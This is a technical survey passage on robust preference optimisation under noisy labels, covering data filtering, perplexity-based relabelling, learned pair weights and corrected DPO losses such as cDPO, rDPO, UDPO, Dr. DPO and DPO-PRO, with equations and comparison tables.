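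For five kinds of filter, Yeh and Li compared dropping the flagged pairs with swapping their labels. Dropping gave a higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. Two of the four exceptions came from the unanimous vote, which is the committee's strictest test, so the pairs it flags probably include the highest share of truly wrong labels. They also read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote flagged on HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning, so swapping the label doesn't help.

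Yeh and Li's explanation of why the committee beat GPT-4o is less convincing. They found that the two often disagreed when both responses were harmful, and they argue that GPT-4o keeps about half of these pairs by chance, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But the committee removes a pair only if at least four of its six members vote against the label. If the members voted at random, this would happen for 34% of pairs, so the committee would remove fewer of them than GPT-4o.

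They also conclude that removing 20 to 30% of pairs works best, which is close to the estimated noise rate in Anthropic's dialogues. They tested two filters on each dataset, at removal rates from 10 to 40%. By average reward, 10% was best in four of the eight cases and 20 or 30% in only three, though win-or-tie rates fit their conclusion better.

The majority vote also worked well with other losses. With Llama3-8B, it raised average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of loss and dataset, including all four that used the corrected DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. This suggests that cleaning still helps when the loss already allows for noise. With four other base models, rewards rose in all eight cases on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data but in only three of eight on the other two datasets.

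Two features of the design limit what these gains show about preference labels. First, cleaning also changed the supervised fine-tuning data, so some of the improvement may come from that earlier stage. Dropping a pair removed its chosen response, and swapping a label trained the model to imitate the response originally rejected. Second, the most successful method used reward models to select data, and another reward model scored the results, so any bias the reward models share would be counted as quality. Yeh and Li point out that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many correct labels each method removed.

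### Relabelling by perplexity

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, developed a more selective way of swapping labels, called PerpCorrect. For every pair, it computes

$$\text{PPLDiff} = \log \text{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \text{PPL}(x, y_l)$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the prompt and response together. A model that has learned people's preferences should find the better response more predictable, so a high value suggests a wrong label. Before preference training, the values for correct and wrong labels overlap almost completely. PerpCorrect therefore trains a separate model, the surrogate, to tell them apart:

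1. Train the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs with verified labels.
2. Compute PPLDiff for the noisy dataset and fit two normal curves of equal width, with means at the same distance on either side of zero. The relative size of the curves estimates the noise rate.
3. Add the pairs with the most extreme values to the surrogate's training data, after swapping the labels of those with very high values. Repeat with more pairs each round.
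4. Choose the round in which the curves overlap least, and swap the labels of all pairs above the point where they cross.

(The paper's description of the last step swaps the labels below the crossing point, which contradicts its own definition of PPLDiff.)

Above the crossing point, a label is more likely to be wrong than right, so swapping it improves the data on average. The benefit depends on how well the surrogate separates the two curves. If 20% of the labels are wrong, swapping reduces that share to about 11% when the curves' means are two standard deviations apart, and to less than 2% when they are four apart.

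Kong and colleagues randomly flipped 10 to 40% of the labels in Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's dialogue data, and trained Llama2-7B on the result. The model ranked test pairs more accurately when trained with PerpCorrect than with plain DPO or either of two corrected losses.

Off-distribution responses could mislead PerpCorrect. If a stronger model wrote most of the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the chosen responses may have higher perplexity even when their labels are correct, and PerpCorrect would tend to swap those labels. Subtracting the perplexity difference under the untrained model would remove much of this effect. *PLC-DPO*, a newer relabelling method, already includes such a correction because it uses margins between the policy and the reference model.

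### Learned pair weights

A learned weight lets a doubtful pair keep some influence. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, first derive what ideal weights would do. If a share p of people prefer response A to response B, but only a share q of the noisy labels do, DPO recovers the clean margin when labels for A weigh

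$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

times as much as labels for B. With p = 0.90 and 20% random flips, q is 0.74 and the ratio is 3.2.

Nobody knows p in practice, so their method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to set the weights. The network sees a pair's margin and the sum of the implicit rewards of its two responses. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network gives every pair in the batch a weight between 0 and 1, and the policy takes a trial step on the weighted DPO loss.
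2. On a second batch, the trial policy compares each pair's responses under the original prompt and under a version translated into Chinese and back. If its preference under the original prompt is at least 60% confident, that preference becomes the target under the translated prompt.
3. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on these targets. It shifts the policy's parameters slightly in both directions along this gradient and records how each training pair's own loss changes.
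4. The network learns to give more weight to pairs whose updates would make the policy more consistent between the two prompts.
5. The policy discards the trial step and takes its real step with the new weights.

The small shifts in step 3 replace an exact calculation that would need far more memory.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch with some pairs randomly flipped, and GPT-5.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. In the table, rDPO is Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, and Dr. DPO is Wu and colleagues' loss, whose parameter β′ controls how far to trust each pair. The fixed weight is σ(Δ), with no learning. The last column gives the share of the total weight on flipped pairs, calculated from the average learned weights.

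| Data and flip rate | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Fixed weight | PACMR-DPO | Weight on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 45.4% | 55.4% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 10% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 61.1% | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 44.5% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 39% |

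These win rates don't count ties as wins, so a method can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still be clearly ahead. On HH with 40% of pairs flipped, PACMR-DPO won 40.6% of the comparisons and lost 16.6%. The network gave flipped pairs an average weight of 0.50 and the rest 0.52, so it had hardly learned to recognise the flipped ones. Much of the advantage over DPO in that setting must therefore come from something else.

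Some of the other gains depend on the confidence threshold in step 2. On TL;DR at 20% flips, the win rate was 61.6% with a 60% threshold, but 54.6% with 55% and 50.9% with 70%, both slightly below Dr. DPO's. Replacing the translated prompts with verified preference labels changed the win rate by less than 2 points in four of the six settings and lowered it by 6 to 9 points in the other two. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small verified set may not represent the full range of preferences.

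The proof that ideal weights recover the clean optimum assumes clean labels in step 2, so it doesn't cover the consistency check that PACMR-DPO uses. A policy that always prefers longer responses will do so under both versions of a prompt. The check would reward this consistency, so it doesn't protect against a bias the policy has already learned.

### Dropping careless annotators

Cai and Li's method uses only how often each user prefers the output of the stronger of two models, so it needs no judge of the individual responses. The algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each user's attentiveness from that guess and the user's choices, and then uses these estimates to improve the guess. It repeats this until the estimates settle, after which the developer drops the labels of the least attentive users.

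Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. In two tests with UltraFeedback prompts, dropping the least attentive 20% of users raised the win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67% and from 58% to 64%. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the gains were 6 and 1 points. A stricter cutoff worked better when half of all labels were random, which is consistent with the rule for size and purity.

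Fifty labels give only a rough estimate of a user's attentiveness. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time, and each observed rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. In that setting, selecting users by their true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, gave a win rate of 67%, compared with 64% when selecting by estimated attentiveness. The method can find random errors that come mostly from careless users, but not mistakes that careful users make on close pairs or biases that most users share.

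### Whether to drop difficult pairs

Filters that rely on scores tend to remove close pairs, even when their labels are correct. The case for removing close pairs is that their labels are often wrong and the two responses differ little in quality. But close pairs can contain information that the rest of the data lacks. Suppose response A is excellent, B is good and C is poor. If a filter keeps A over C and B over C but drops A over B, and the remaining labels are unanimous, the data provide no basis for the policy to prefer A to B.

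Studies disagree on how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that Khaki and colleagues (2024) and Gou and Nguyen (2024) found that larger gaps improve DPO, while Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and Xiao and colleagues (2025) found moderate gaps better. Pan and colleagues argue that large gaps help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen responses. In their experiments, better chosen responses improved the policy even when the gap stayed the same, whereas changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. If so, filtering by the gap alone fails to separate close pairs of excellent responses, which are worth keeping, from close pairs of poor ones, which are not.

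"Difficult" can also describe the prompt or how hard the pair is for the model to fit. In PrefCleanBench, keeping only 6,000 complex prompts raised average reward on three of the four datasets, though by less than 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues found that dropping high-loss pairs lowered general benchmark scores. Razin and colleagues use a similarity score to remove close pairs and so prevent likelihood displacement, but the score does not measure whether the labels are correct.

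When the two responses in a pair are close in quality, collecting more labels is an alternative to trusting a single doubtful label or discarding the pair. If the labels split three to two, training on all of them gives the policy a weak preference.

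## Changing the loss so that wrong labels push less

A developer can keep the whole dataset and change the loss instead of removing or relabelling pairs. Most corrected losses keep DPO's margin Δ and change only the pair weight, so they need almost no extra compute. They differ mainly in how much weight they give a pair when the policy disagrees with its label.

### Three corrections that use an assumed noise rate

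Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in a short note in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. It mixes DPO's loss on the pair with the loss for the reversed label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] + \varepsilon\big[-\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

cDPO weights each pair by σ(−Δ) − ε. This weight reaches zero at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and past that point the loss pushes the margin back down. This limits how far the policy can memorise a single label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's average push is σ(−Δ) − 0.2, and cDPO with ε = 0.2 lowers it to σ(−Δ) − 0.32. Learning then stops at a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39. On average, cDPO has the same effect as flipping a random 20% of the already noisy labels. Liang and colleagues point out that noise leaves cDPO's optimum unchanged only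 at ε = 0.5, which is useless because the target margin is then zero for every pair.

Robust DPO (rDPO), the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] - \varepsilon\big[-\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Its pair weight is σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε). On data with a true noise rate of η, the average push towards the better response is

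$$(1-\eta)\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big]-\eta\Big[\sigma(\Delta)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big] = \sigma(-\Delta) + \frac{\varepsilon-\eta}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If ε equals η, the last term vanishes and the average push is the same as with clean labels. However, the weight of a single pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2. These constant pushes cancel only across similar pairs, so when the policy memorises individual labels, they raise every margin, including those of flipped pairs. Under DPO, a memorised margin takes about 145 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5, but under rDPO with ε = 0.2 it takes only a little over twice as long. The loss also has no lower bound, so training needs a separate stopping criterion.

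Unbiased DPO (UDPO), from Wang and colleagues, applies their Unbiased Reward Model loss to the policy's log-ratios. Apart from a constant, the loss is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)]$, so the noise is inside the logarithm. With $a = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, the pair weight is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+a} - \sigma(\Delta)$$

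The second term is the probability, implied by the policy alone, that the chosen response is better. The first is that probability after updating on the label with Bayes' rule. At Δ = −3 and ε = 0.2, the label raises the probability from 4.7% to 16.6%, so the weight is 0.119. DPO treats the label as certain, which raises the probability to 100% and makes the weight 0.953.

The table below compares the losses at ε = 0.2. The last three columns give the average push when 20% of labels are flipped, with Δ measured towards the better response.

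| Loss | Weight at Δ = −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 2 | Average push at Δ = −3 | Push at 0 | Push at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.753 | 0.300 | −0.081 |
| cDPO | 0.753 | 0.300 | −0.081 | 0.633 | 0.180 | −0.201 |
| rDPO | 1.286 | 0.833 | 0.453 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| UDPO | 0.119 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.180 | 0.023 |

When ε is set correctly, rDPO and UDPO lead to the same final margins. For example, if 90% of people prefer one response, both recover the clean margin of 2.20. But UDPO pushes much less than rDPO on badly misranked pairs.

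No correction restores the information lost to flipped labels. At Δ = 0, the average push under all four losses is 60% of a single pair's weight, so their first updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. The corrections start to matter once the margins have spread out.

UDPO's small weights can slow training. With $a = 0.8$, the weight never exceeds 0.056. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer α-UDPO, which rescales the loss as α-URM does, here by a factor of about 18. They trained with AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the rescaling should matter less than under plain gradient descent. In their tests on HH, α-UDPO did well at larger values of $a$, while UDPO was more sensitive to the choice of $a$.

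### Losses that tolerate flips without an assumed rate

Under IPO's squared loss, random flips multiply every stopping margin by the same factor, 1 − 2η, which a smaller β can undo. With 20% flips and β at 0.06, IPO has the same optimum as with clean labels and β at 0.1. A developer who tunes β is therefore already correcting for random flips. The same correction doesn't work for DPO, because flips shrink its margins by different factors. Even in IPO, the smaller β magnifies random errors in the fitted margins, and outliers still get unbounded weight.

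ROPO adds a term σ(−Δ) to DPO's loss, with α times as much weight. The pair weight becomes

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

where the constant in front sets the peak weight to 1. (*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* prints this factor with a minus sign inside the bracket, which contradicts its own formula for the loss.) The added term has a weight of σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which is the same for Δ and −Δ. A correct pair and its flipped counterpart therefore get equal weight, and flips can weaken the average push of this term but never reverse it. On its own, the term would give any majority preference an infinite margin, whether 51% or 99% of people hold it. The DPO part softens this. With α = 14, the value that Liang and colleagues use in their main experiments, the stopping margin is 3.81 at 20% flips and 2.04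 at 40%, compared with DPO's 1.39 and 0.41.

The full method also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each prompt it drops, the policy writes several new responses. The algorithm pairs them with the original responses, labels the originals as better and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and comparing its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval:

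| Version | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filter and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

They call the filter the most effective part, but in this table the loss adds 3.7 points at 40% flips and the filter adds 1.7. Without added flips, the loss alone does slightly worse than DPO. That comparison is loose because the DPO figure comes from a published model, not their own run.

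The ROPO paper also claims that its loss separates flipped pairs from correct ones. Among the fifth of TL;DR pairs with the highest loss, 60% were flipped under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. But both losses fall as the margin grows, so for any given policy they rank pairs in the same order. The better separation must therefore come from the margins that training with ROPO's loss produced.

### Dr. DPO's batch weights

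Dr. DPO has no assumed noise rate either. Wu and colleagues replace the average loss over N pairs with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta'\log\left[\frac1N\sum_{i}\sigma(\Delta_i)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

Differentiating with respect to one margin, with σ′ = σ(1 − σ), gives

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta_i} = \frac1N\cdot\frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j\sigma(\Delta_j)^{1/\beta'}}\cdot\sigma(-\Delta_i)$$

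The last factor is DPO's weight. The middle one compares the policy's fit on this pair with its fit on the rest of the batch, and a smaller β′ further reduces the weight of poorly fitted pairs. In a batch of ten pairs, two of them flipped and all with a margin of 2 towards the better response, the flipped pairs account for 65% of the total weight under DPO. Under Dr. DPO, they account for 40% with β′ at 2, 20% with β′ at 1 and 3% with β′ at 0.5.

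At the default β′ = 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over a whole dataset means maximising the average σ(Δ), which is the same as minimising ROPO's added term. In practice, the average covers only one batch. With one pair per batch, Dr. DPO is identical to DPO, so code that computes the loss separately on very small batches loses most of the correction.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues with Pythia-2.8B. Without added flips, it ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, it ranked 58.8% correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO, so most of its advantage was present without added flips. Its win rate over the dataset's chosen responses rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40% flips, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Flips can't improve a dataset, so the rise suggests that single runs in this test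 vary by several points. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO had a KL divergence from the reference model of 7.96, against 8.32 for DPO, so its advantage didn't come from drifting further from that model.

### Soft labels and DPO-PRO

If several annotators label each pair, or a judge gives a probability, the developer has a soft label $\hat p$, such as 0.75. cDPO can use it directly in place of 1 − ε, so the target margin becomes $\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$, or 1.10 in this case. Geometric DPO (GDPO), from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, instead multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$:

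$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

GDPO weights each pair by $(2\hat p-1)\,\sigma(-(2\hat p-1)\Delta)$. A pair with $\hat p = 0.75$ starts with half the weight it has in DPO, but its margin $\Delta$ has no upper limit. GDPO and cDPO differ most on a tie ($\hat p = 0.5$), where GDPO gives the pair no weight and cDPO pulls its margin back to zero.

On Plasma Plan, the dataset of everyday plans, GDPO beat PaLM 2-L's plans on 85.5% of test prompts, DPO on 83.2% and cDPO on 76.0%. Without the training pairs labelled 0.8 or higher, the figures were 86.9%, 84.8% and 68.6%. Yet cDPO predicted preferences on held-out pairs most accurately on average. The paper explains this with a toy problem in which most of the training data lies in a region of low reward. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed in that region. DPO and GDPO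 exaggerated the differences in reward enough to move the most likely action out of it. The language models always generated the most likely next token, so exaggeration may have helped in the same way. A smaller β might give cDPO some of this benefit.

GDPO gives less weight to pairs whose labels are uncertain, but it doesn't protect against labels that are confidently wrong. If a judge is 95% confident that the worse response is better, the pair keeps nearly its full weight.

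Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, add a margin of safety to soft labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the preference probability and trains on the worst value of $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

The worst value of $p$ lies $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ away from $q$, in whichever direction raises the loss. DPO's losses for the two possible labels differ by Δ, so using this value is the same as adding a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|\Delta|$ to the soft-label loss, as long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1.

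DPO-PRO's penalty shrinks the optimal margins and sets some to zero. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 80% gives an optimal margin of 0.72, compared with 1.39 under plain DPO, and any label between 35% and 65% gives a margin of zero. On a misranked pair, DPO-PRO pushes harder than plain DPO, while UDPO pushes less. At Δ = −3 and $q$ = 0.8, DPO-PRO raises the weight from 0.753 to 0.879. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO, unless the developer first smooths the labels.

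Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. They simulated flipped labels by mixing each preference probability with its reverse. Without noise, the best DPO-PRO setting won 32.6% of comparisons scored by a reward model, against 29.8% for DPO and 29.4% for Dr. DPO. At 30% noise, Dr. DPO led with 29.1%, followed by DPO with 28.2% and DPO-PRO with at most 27.8%, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO led at every noise level. They used batches of two pairs, which gives Dr. DPO few pairs to compare. DPO-PRO led again at 60% noise, where the labels favour the worse response on average. At that noise level, all the mixed probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, so with ρ = 0.1 the optimal margin is zero for every pair. DPO-PRO's lead at that setting is what one would expect of a policy that learns almost nothing from misleading data.

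They also trained a model to write reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9% and DPO's was 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO's was 35.3% and DPO's was 55.0%. Noise is unlikely to have improved DPO-PRO this much, so chance probably had a large effect on these win rates.

### Why these losses don't fix off-distribution responses

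Every loss so far multiplies the same difference between two log-probability gradients by some factor. The factor can change how far a pair moves the policy, but not which responses the pair acts on. In ordinary training, all margins start at zero, so a pair of responses from another source starts with the same weight as a pair sampled from the policy.

cDPO, rDPO, UDPO, ROPO and the soft-label losses model only errors in the labels. DPO-PRO covers a shift in preferences, for example between the annotators and the eventual users, but explicitly treats prompts and responses as reliable. Kim and colleagues argue that developers control how they collect these, while uncertainty about preferences persists however much data they gather. That is reasonable when the policy writes its own pairs, but much less so for someone who reuses a public dataset.

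Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) and Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) hedge against a shift in prompts, responses and labels together by training against the worst distribution within some distance of the data. Kim and colleagues, who cite both papers, consider this too cautious because the worst distribution may consist of prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Worst-case training also conflicts with tolerance for flipped labels, because it gives more weight to pairs that the policy fits badly. In the batch of ten pairs above, with β′ at 1, a worst-case version of Dr. DPO would put 93% of the total weight on the two flipped pairs. Dr. DPO itself tolerates flips because its objective selects the most favourable reweighting of the data, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a worst-case method.

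They did find that lowering β helps when the reference model is poor. When they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on low-quality film reviews before running DPO, a β of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On HH, they added rejected responses to the fine-tuning data, and the best β fell as the share of those responses rose. A smaller β lets the policy move further from a bad starting point, but it doesn't make the training pairs any more suitable.

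### How the losses compare in practice

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these losses. They used the same models, added label flips and judge (GPT-5) as in their best-of-20 test of reward models, but here the judge compared the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a policy trained for three epochs.

| Model | Loss | HH 0% | HH 20% | HH 40% | TL;DR 0% | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 40% |
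|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| | IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| | rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| | Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| | UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| | α-UDPO | 90.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 78.2 |
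| Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| | cDPO | 72.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| | IPO | 71.7 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| | rDPO | 78.8 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| | Dr. DPO | 80.2 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| | UDPO | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| | α-UDPO | 81.3 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 71.5 |

cDPO does about as well as DPO on HH and mostly worse on TL;DR, as its average push would suggest. rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO all beat DPO clearly. At 40% flips on HH, they lead it by 12 to 16 points with Llama and 10 to 15 with Qwen.

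The differences among the three are less certain. With Llama, UDPO leads rDPO on HH by just 1 to 3 points, and Dr. DPO wins on TL;DR at 40% flips, almost 5 points ahead of α-UDPO. With Qwen, UDPO leads the other two on HH by 3 to 8 points. As in the reward-model test, only the corrected losses had settings to tune, and picking the best of three can add about a point by chance. On TL;DR without added flips, DPO trails IPO by 14 points with Llama. Existing label errors probably don't explain that whole gap, so a better choice of β or fewer epochs might have helped DPO.

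The ranking also held when errors were concentrated on close pairs. With Qwen on HH and an average flip rate of 40%, UDPO scored 68.0%, rDPO 63.7% and DPO 56.4%. On UltraFeedback, with no added flips and models of 8 billion parameters, UDPO scored 74.3% with Llama and 60.6% with Qwen. IPO was within 3 points of UDPO with both models, while Dr. DPO was hardly better than DPO. Three people also judged 100 prompts from the Qwen run at 40% flips on HH. They gave UDPO 67.6% and DPO 62.6%, a gap of 5 points, compared with 9 when GPT-5 judged the same prompts.

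Researchers tend to test their own method under conditions in which it does well. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO beats DPO by 14.6 points in Wang and colleagues' test with Llama on HH, by 4.5 points in Wu and colleagues' test with Pythia on HH, and by 0.6 points in Liang and colleagues' test with Mistral on UltraFeedback. The models and datasets differ, but each study's new method beats rDPO.

### Wrong labels and lessons not yet learned

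DPO gives misranked pairs a large weight because the policy has the most to learn from them. When two such pairs have the same Δ, a loss that depends only on Δ gives them the same weight, even if one has a wrong label and the other has a correct label that the policy hasn't learned.

When the policy and a label disagree, the chance that the label is wrong depends on the stage of training and the share of flipped labels. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, independently of the policy's own errors. If the policy ranks 65% of pairs correctly, only 32% of the disagreements come from wrong labels. In the other 68%, the label is correct and the policy still has to learn it. At 85% accuracy, wrong labels account for 59% of disagreements. If only 5% of labels are flipped, they account for 23% even at 85% accuracy. Reducing the weight of misranked pairs early in training, or on fairly clean data, therefore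 mostly suppresses correctly labelled pairs.

The danger is greatest for exceptions to a general rule. Suppose short answers are better for most prompts in a dataset, but legal questions need long ones. A policy that has learned to prefer short answers might have a margin of −3 on the legal pairs, even though every label is right. Under DPO, such a pair weighs 1.9 times as much as one with a margin of zero. That ratio falls to 0.4 under UDPO with ε = 0.2, to 0.2 with $a$ = 0.8, and to 0.18 under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1. The policy may still learn the exception, but more slowly, and training may end first. UDPO's use of Bayes' rule is justified only if the policy's implied probabilities are accurate, and on these pairs they strongly favour the wrong answer.

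Dr. DPO showed the same weakness when Cho and colleagues tested it on length-biased labels. rDPO avoids the problem by keeping its full push on misranked pairs, but it is more exposed to memorised labels. One compromise is to start with plain DPO and switch to a corrected loss later, much as CompassDPO delays one of its controls. Before relying on such a loss, a developer can have experts check a sample of the pairs it would give the least weight. If most of the labels on these pairs are right, the loss is discarding useful data.

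### Choosing ε when the noise rate is unknown

The best starting point for ε is an estimate from relabelled pairs that counts only mistakes, not differences of taste. If 30% of careful readers prefer detailed summaries and a developer sets ε to 0.3 by counting their labels as mistakes, both rDPO and UDPO will push the margin in favour of short summaries towards infinity.

For rDPO, overestimating the noise rate is worse than underestimating it. With a true noise rate of 20% and unanimous true preferences, the margin stops growing at 1.95 when ε = 0.1, which is still better than DPO's 1.39. When ε = 0.3, the average push never falls below 0.25, so the margin keeps growing steadily for as long as training lasts. Wu and colleagues note that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues improved on DPO with ε = 0.1 on HH without adding any label flips. Estimates of the existing noise in that dataset are well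 above 10%, so ε = 0.1 was probably a safe underestimate.

UDPO stops at the same margin as rDPO when ε is too low, but is less affected when ε is too high. With ε = 0.3 and 20% flips, its average push at Δ = 5 is only about 0.001, compared with 0.26 for rDPO. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest $a$ = 0.8 as a default for α-UDPO, as they do for α-URM. This default is reasonable for clear-cut preferences in very noisy data. But where people often disagree, it erases differences in the strength of their preferences, as it does for reward models, and gives little weight to exceptions. If relabelling suggests 20% noise, ε of about 0.2 is a better choice.

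Held-out pairs can help choose between settings, even when their labels are noisy. Random label flips shrink the accuracy differences between policies but, on average, keep the policies in the same order. DPO's loss on the same pairs is less reliable for this, because noisy labels make it favour policies with smaller margins. UDPO's losses at different values of $a$ can be compared only after adding back $\log(1 + a)$, the constant that Wang and colleagues drop. A few hundred pairs can separate only settings whose accuracy differs by several percentage points, so a coarse grid such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 is enough.

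A single ε is a compromise when labels come from sources of different quality. Wang and colleagues derive their correction for each pair separately, so each source can have its own ε. If experts are wrong on 5% of pairs and casual users on 30%, UDPO gives expert labels a starting weight of 0.45 and casual users' labels a starting weight of 0.20. Separate rates don't help with a bias that both groups share.

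## Sampling responses from the model being trained

Developers can sample the responses in each pair from the policy itself, so that few of them are off-distribution. Correcting the loss can't achieve this because it doesn't change which responses a pair contains. However, two samples from one model are often so similar that a judge struggles to tell which is better, so sampling from the policy can add wrong labels.

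### The procedure and its cost

For each prompt, the developer samples several responses from the policy, often between two and eight, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. A reward model or a language-model judge scores them. The developer keeps two, usually the highest- and lowest-scoring, as the chosen and rejected responses, and runs DPO on these pairs.

The method that takes the least compute does all the sampling in one batch before training. With 40,000 prompts and five samples each, the policy writes 200,000 responses and the judge scores them all. This data goes out of date as training changes the policy. Developers can repeat the cycle with the latest checkpoint, though three rounds take three times the compute of one. In fully online training, the policy writes new responses before every update. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*,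 point out that generating responses alongside training takes more time and hardware.

### Evidence for on-policy pairs

Two papers from 2024 helped make on-policy sampling the usual advice. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues) found, through experiments and theory, that methods with on-policy sampling generally do better. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) compared online and offline methods experimentally, and its results also favoured on-policy data.

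*3D-Properties* tests the effect of on-policy data separately for chosen and rejected responses. Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, wrote eight answers to each problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4 picked the best and worst answers using the official solution. Dropping problems where all the answers were good or all were bad left 5,826 pairs. For off-policy data, the researchers used the official solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as rejected ones. They ran DPO for one epoch on each of the four combinations of chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the share of test problems on which GPT-4 awarded full marks for both answer and working. SuperCLUE-Math is a separate test set not used in training.

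| Chosen from | Rejected from | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.7% | 79.5% | 6.0% | 46.3% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 29.9% | 80.2% | 7.9% | 52.8% |
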